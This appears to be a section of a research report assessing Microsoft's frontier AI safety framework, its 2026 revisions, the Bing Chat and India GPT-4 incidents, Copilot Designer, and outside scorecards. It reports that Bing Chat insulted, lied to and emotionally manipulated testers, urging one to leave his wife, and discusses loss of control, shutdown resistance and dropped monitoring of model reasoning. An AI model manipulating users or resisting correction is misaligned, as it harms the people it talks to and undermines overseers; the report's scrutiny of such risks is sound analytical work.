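Microsoft has set no thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, which it added in 2026. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behavior at scale. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for both and what level of risk to accept. Admitting this is better than inventing a threshold, but without defined risk levels, "reduce the risk to medium" has no clear meaning,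 and nobody can say in advance what would trigger the promised pause.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI, the unit led by Mustafa Suleyman that builds the company's own models, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that it also bans help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations. A revised version is due by the end of the year and is to guide model development from 2027. Crampton's office writes rules for the people who build and release AI, whereas the code describes how the models should behave. The two could support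 each other, because "never resist shutdown" is a definite requirement that testers can check. But training a model on the code does not prove that it will comply, so the code cannot replace the tests that the framework still lacks.

### Models that Microsoft sells but did not train

Microsoft also sells models from OpenAI and other developers, but the framework covers very few of them. Its assessments apply to an outside model if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it, which means using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, nearly half the computation estimated above for training MAI-Thinking-1. Adapting a model for a product normally takes far less. Microsoft can therefore offer an OpenAI model unchanged, or lightly adapted, without rating it under the framework.

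Products built on these models still have to meet the Responsible AI Standard, and business customers must follow Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. In 2023 Microsoft promised to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results. The two companies also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models.

For models that another company trained, Microsoft's safety depends largely on that developer's judgment, and the promise to pause in Microsoft's own framework does not help. A model that can help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whoever trained it, though there is a good case for leaving most of the testing to the developer, which knows the model best and controls its training.

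### What changed in 2026

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said the revised framework did not "reflect shifts in operational policy" but gave more information about existing practice. The change log in the framework lists a new scope and a new schedule for the deeper assessment. Comparing the text with Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) shows how much moved:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
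|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that Microsoft builds for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models covered by frontier rules in laws such as the EU, California and New York acts, and substantially fine-tuned models |
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk profile |
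| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days for material revisions |
| Automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Listed as a possible safeguard | Not listed |

The framework is now stricter in some ways. The EU's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old one, so the framework should now cover some models it would previously have missed. Microsoft also added a round of screening after post-training, and it has less freedom to keep changes private.

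Other changes give Microsoft more latitude. The old scope could cover a cheaply trained model because of its abilities, whereas the new one depends on how lawmakers define a frontier model. The 2025 version defined "frontier capabilities" as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general skill, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Microsoft still uses the term to decide which models need the deeper assessment, but no longer defines it.

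The new schedule is the hardest change to reconcile with Microsoft's statement. Perhaps no model had yet needed a deeper assessment, so there was no six-monthly check to abandon. The statement would then be technically true, but Microsoft still weakened a written commitment. If a model had needed a deeper assessment, Microsoft either stopped a check it had been doing or had not been doing a check it had promised.

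### Where the law now applies

Much of the revision follows new laws. The EU finished its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act. The code's safety chapter lists four systemic risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, which is very probably why Microsoft added those two.

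The chapter also requires developers of models with systemic risk to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, which Microsoft has not yet done for the two new categories. METR (2025) notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A framework without thresholds for two of its categories does not seem to meet that definition. Microsoft has reported following the code's transparency chapter for its image generator MAI-Image-1 by publishing a model card and a summary of the training data, which is much easier than showing that a powerful model is safe.

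California's act bears more directly on whether Microsoft must keep its promises. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they do not follow it. If Microsoft trains a model that large, a court could enforce its voluntary promise to pause. A public lawsuit would matter more to a company of Microsoft's size than the fine, which is trivial. The act still lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents to the state.

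Microsoft has also agreed to give governments access to its models. In May 2026 the company announced partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The US partnership focuses on better ways to test AI systems by attacking them, including shared datasets and reproducible procedures. The UK partnership covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them and how chatbots behave in sensitive conversations.

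In her foreword to the 2026 transparency report, Crampton presents these partnerships as a way to strengthen evaluation. Microsoft's announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, gives the more specific reason that testing for national security risks requires knowledge that governments have and companies do not. This is persuasive. A company's engineers are badly placed to judge whether a model's advice would remove a real obstacle to building a biological weapon, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Government testers could therefore find a danger that Microsoft had missed. But Microsoft describes both arrangements as collaborations and does not mention any power for either institute to delay or block a release.

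## What incidents and outside assessments show

Neither of the government institutes that test Microsoft's models can stop a release. The Deployment Safety Board, at least on paper, did give OpenAI a say in what Microsoft released to the public. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one would need a joint review, including an assessment of what it could do, before it was first released or deployed in a product. The companies set up the process in 2021, well before any law required one, and Microsoft said GPT-4 had gone through it.

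About a year before that statement, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on members of the public without the board's approval.

### The India test

In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney in its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that some users were talking to GPT-4 without knowing it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

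Microsoft has given three accounts of what happened. In February 2023, the company told reporters that Sydney was an old chat feature based on "earlier models", according to Fortune (2023). In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had used an unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's communications chief, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that a predecessor to the board had approved the first GPT-4 release, in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published that week, treated the claim as weak, partly because Microsoft denied it. Shaw later confirmed that Bing had used an early GPT-4 in India.

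Microsoft later corrected its denial about which model Bing had been running on real users eighteen months earlier. A press office can get a technical detail wrong, but either the company kept such poor records of its own experiments that it could not answer reliably, or it could have and the denial is harder to excuse.

The model was in a live product and the people in India were ordinary users, so it would be a weak defense for Microsoft to argue that a small experiment is not a release and did not need the board's review. But any review that begins at "deployment" has a gap, because product teams at search companies constantly run experiments on live traffic and seldom think of them as launches.

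### What witnesses said about the board

The India test came up again in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the companies needed to establish, while the stakes were low, that people would reliably follow the process. This is the fairest reading of the incident, because nobody has shown that the test seriously harmed anyone, but a Microsoft team was able to go around the board.

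OpenAI's directors did not hear about the breach from Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account, which says Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of "the breach" when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

OpenAI's leaders also seem to have taken the board's approval process lightly. In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model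 to skip the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. Musk's lawyer said that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but according to Piedmont Exedra he was asking an expert witness to assume this, so it has less weight than Murati's sworn account.

Toner's testimony raises doubts about the reviews that did take place. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's view that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety and that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Lopatto also noticed that Microsoft's lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. Microsoft's absence may be a good defense against complaints about how Altman ran OpenAI, but that defense doesn't apply to the test in India because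 Microsoft ran it.

The board relied on both companies to submit their models for review, and both had strong commercial reasons to release them quickly. There is no public record of the board blocking a release or of anyone facing consequences for bypassing it.

### Whether the board still exists

The board's current status is unclear. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, and new terms followed in April 2026. Neither company appears to have announced that the board has closed or confirmed that it still meets. Press reports from the Musk v. Altman trial, which also began in April 2026 (Nusca, 2026, *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*), describe it as OpenAI's own board. Microsoft had called it a joint board, so OpenAI may have taken it over.

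OpenAI now has its own Safety and Security Committee, which oversees risk management at the company (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out how it controls models from training to release. Microsoft's framework leaves release decisions to Microsoft's own executives. Each company probably now makes its own release decisions. If so, Microsoft has lost a check on the OpenAI models that its framework mostly doesn't cover.

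### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023. Crampton described three main precautions. The first was grounding, in which Bing gave the model web search results to base its answer on, along with the user's question. Microsoft also had red teams attack the system and limited the first release to people who had joined a waiting list. According to Semafor, Brad Smith wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had built new ways to measure the possible harms, and that some of the work had no precedent.

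Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which Bing insulted them, lied to them and tried to manipulate them emotionally. In the best known, which lasted about two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Mollman (2023) reported that the conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

Grounding could not have prevented this, because search results help a model get facts right and Roose was not asking about facts. A chatbot writes each reply in response to the whole conversation so far, so a long, strange exchange gives it more strange text to continue. Microsoft gave a similar explanation, warning that long sessions could cause problems, as Warren reported in *Microsoft says talking to Bing for too long*. The Bing team said the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended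 to reflect the user's tone.

On February 17 Microsoft imposed a crude but effective remedy, limiting each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that the restrictions came after barely a week of testing. Microsoft began to loosen them a few days later.

Crampton defended gradual release by arguing that a limited number of real users can reveal problems a company cannot find in its own tests, and that the company can fix them before everyone has access. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the same argument to Roose, saying that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The Decoder set out a broader version of the argument, that large models can fulfill their potential for society only if companies develop them with society. Critics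 charged that Microsoft had made the public do its testing, and the people on the waiting list had agreed to try a new search engine, which is not quite the same as volunteering for a safety test.

The argument for gradual release is sound for failures that nobody has seen before, but a user had already reported this one. In November 2022, someone in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was rude and hostile. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, spotted the post after the American launch, and Fortune reported that the Microsoft representative who answered it did not seem to know what Sydney was. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that the early problems were already evident in the Indian tests. Microsoft still launched with the fault in place. A gradual release protects people only if someone reads the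 complaints and has the authority to delay the next stage.

OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. This is weaker evidence than the forum post, which anyone could read, because it relies on an unnamed source's account of a private warning.

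Microsoft seems to have learned from Bing Chat. Its rules for chatbots that people talk to at length address the behavior Roose encountered. But its red teamers usually kept their conversations with MAI-Thinking-1 far shorter than the ones in which Bing went wrong.

### The Ethics and Society team

A month after the Bing launch, Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and that a reorganization in October 2022 had cut it to seven. At a meeting about the reorganization, a vice president told staff that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

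Former members told Platformer that product teams would read the principles from Crampton's office and not know how to apply them, and that their own job had been to show those teams how. They had also warned that Bing Image Creator could harm artists by copying their styles, and had suggested blocking the use of living artists' names as prompts. They said Microsoft began testing the tool in several countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the product to address their concerns.

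Crampton replied that May in a post on the state of the company's program, writing that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. The company had moved some members of the team into user research and design groups and had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service. Closing what remained of Ethics and Society affected seven people. She said experience had shown which structures worked best for getting teams across the company to adopt responsible practices.

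Crampton's figures are good evidence that Microsoft had not abandoned the work, since they count 129 people and the closed team had seven. They are a weaker answer to the former members' complaint that formal rules did not tell engineers enough. A specialist inside a product group sees a design early, when it is easy to change, but usually reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet. The closed team could challenge product groups from the outside. Crampton's office can still do that for Sensitive Uses, but it works mostly through formal review. The closure does not prove that any later product was worse.

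### Copilot Designer

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager who was not on an AI safety team, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. The tool ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He found that the prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced a sexualized picture of a woman. Other prompts produced teenagers with assault rifles and violent scenes about abortion.

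Jones reported his findings internally, and by his account Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down. In January 2024 he wrote to US senators, and Microsoft said at the time that the techniques he had shared did not get past the safety filters in its own image products. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

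Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and had encouraged him to use them. Within days of CNBC's report on his letters, the company blocked several of the prompts he had described, but the tool stayed available.

Jones's tests show that Copilot Designer could produce disturbing pictures from innocent requests, but not how many ordinary users saw them. The episode is better evidence of how Microsoft handled complaints. Jones told CNBC that the product team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and investigated only the most serious. Three months of internal reports had achieved less than a single news story did. He had asked the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, to which Crampton's office reports, for an independent review of how the company handles reports of AI incidents. Microsoft does not appear to have published one.

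Press reports also prompted Microsoft's best-known restriction on a government customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company opened a review, found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The decision shows that Microsoft will enforce its terms against an important customer, but its own monitoring had not uncovered the use before the press did.

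### Scoring the promises

These cases show that particular checks failed, but not how often Microsoft's checks work, because a product that reviewers quietly fixed never makes the news. Two groups of researchers have taken a more systematic approach, scoring Microsoft's public documents against those of other companies. Such scores can show whether a promise is clear and whether the company has published evidence of keeping it.

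Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the pledges that Microsoft and others made in 2023 in their paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Microsoft scored 73.3 percent, or 22 of the 30, and ranked fourth behind OpenAI at 83.3 percent, Anthropic and Google. The average was 53.3 percent, and Apple came last at 13.3 percent.

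The points Microsoft missed are more informative than its rank. It did not get credit for empowering its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Microsoft had already published a great deal about Crampton's office, but its reports did not include refusal figures, which is consistent with this result. Microsoft also missed the point for sharing information with government, which required something like the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic had with the US AI Safety Institute. Its 2026 partnerships with the American and British institutes might well earn that point now.

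The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues used only what companies said about themselves and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the India test could not have lowered Microsoft's score. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company had done something else that contradicted it. The method is fair in that every company controls its own evidence, but companies that publish a lot, as Microsoft does, have an advantage.

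Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, were far less generous. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and they compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". Microsoft got 18 percent, exactly the median:

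| | Microsoft | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 25% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores don't result only from holding a young industry to the standards of an old one.

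Microsoft scored relatively well on how it would respond to known dangers but shared last place on identifying dangers. The identification category covers which risks a company tracks, why it leaves others out, how it looks for new ones and whether it works out how a model could lead to harm. Almost no company had a process for finding unfamiliar kinds of risk. Microsoft received 25 percent on having a dedicated executive risk officer, because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The median was zero, and Anthropic received 75 percent.

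Stelling and colleagues finished scoring before Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, so they almost certainly assessed Microsoft's 2025 framework. The two risks Microsoft added that month would probably raise its worst score. They would do less for its score on risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company is prepared to accept, because they have no thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, mostly because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The researchers disclose a possible conflict of interest: SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

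The 73 percent and 18 percent scores could both be right, because the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether Microsoft had published some evidence of doing what it promised in 2023, and the promises were loose enough that a modest step could count. Stelling and colleagues asked whether a framework was specific enough for outsiders to predict what the company would do and check whether it had done it. They did not judge whether Microsoft's tests work or whether its staff follow the framework, so a company with careful reviewers would still score badly if its document was vague.
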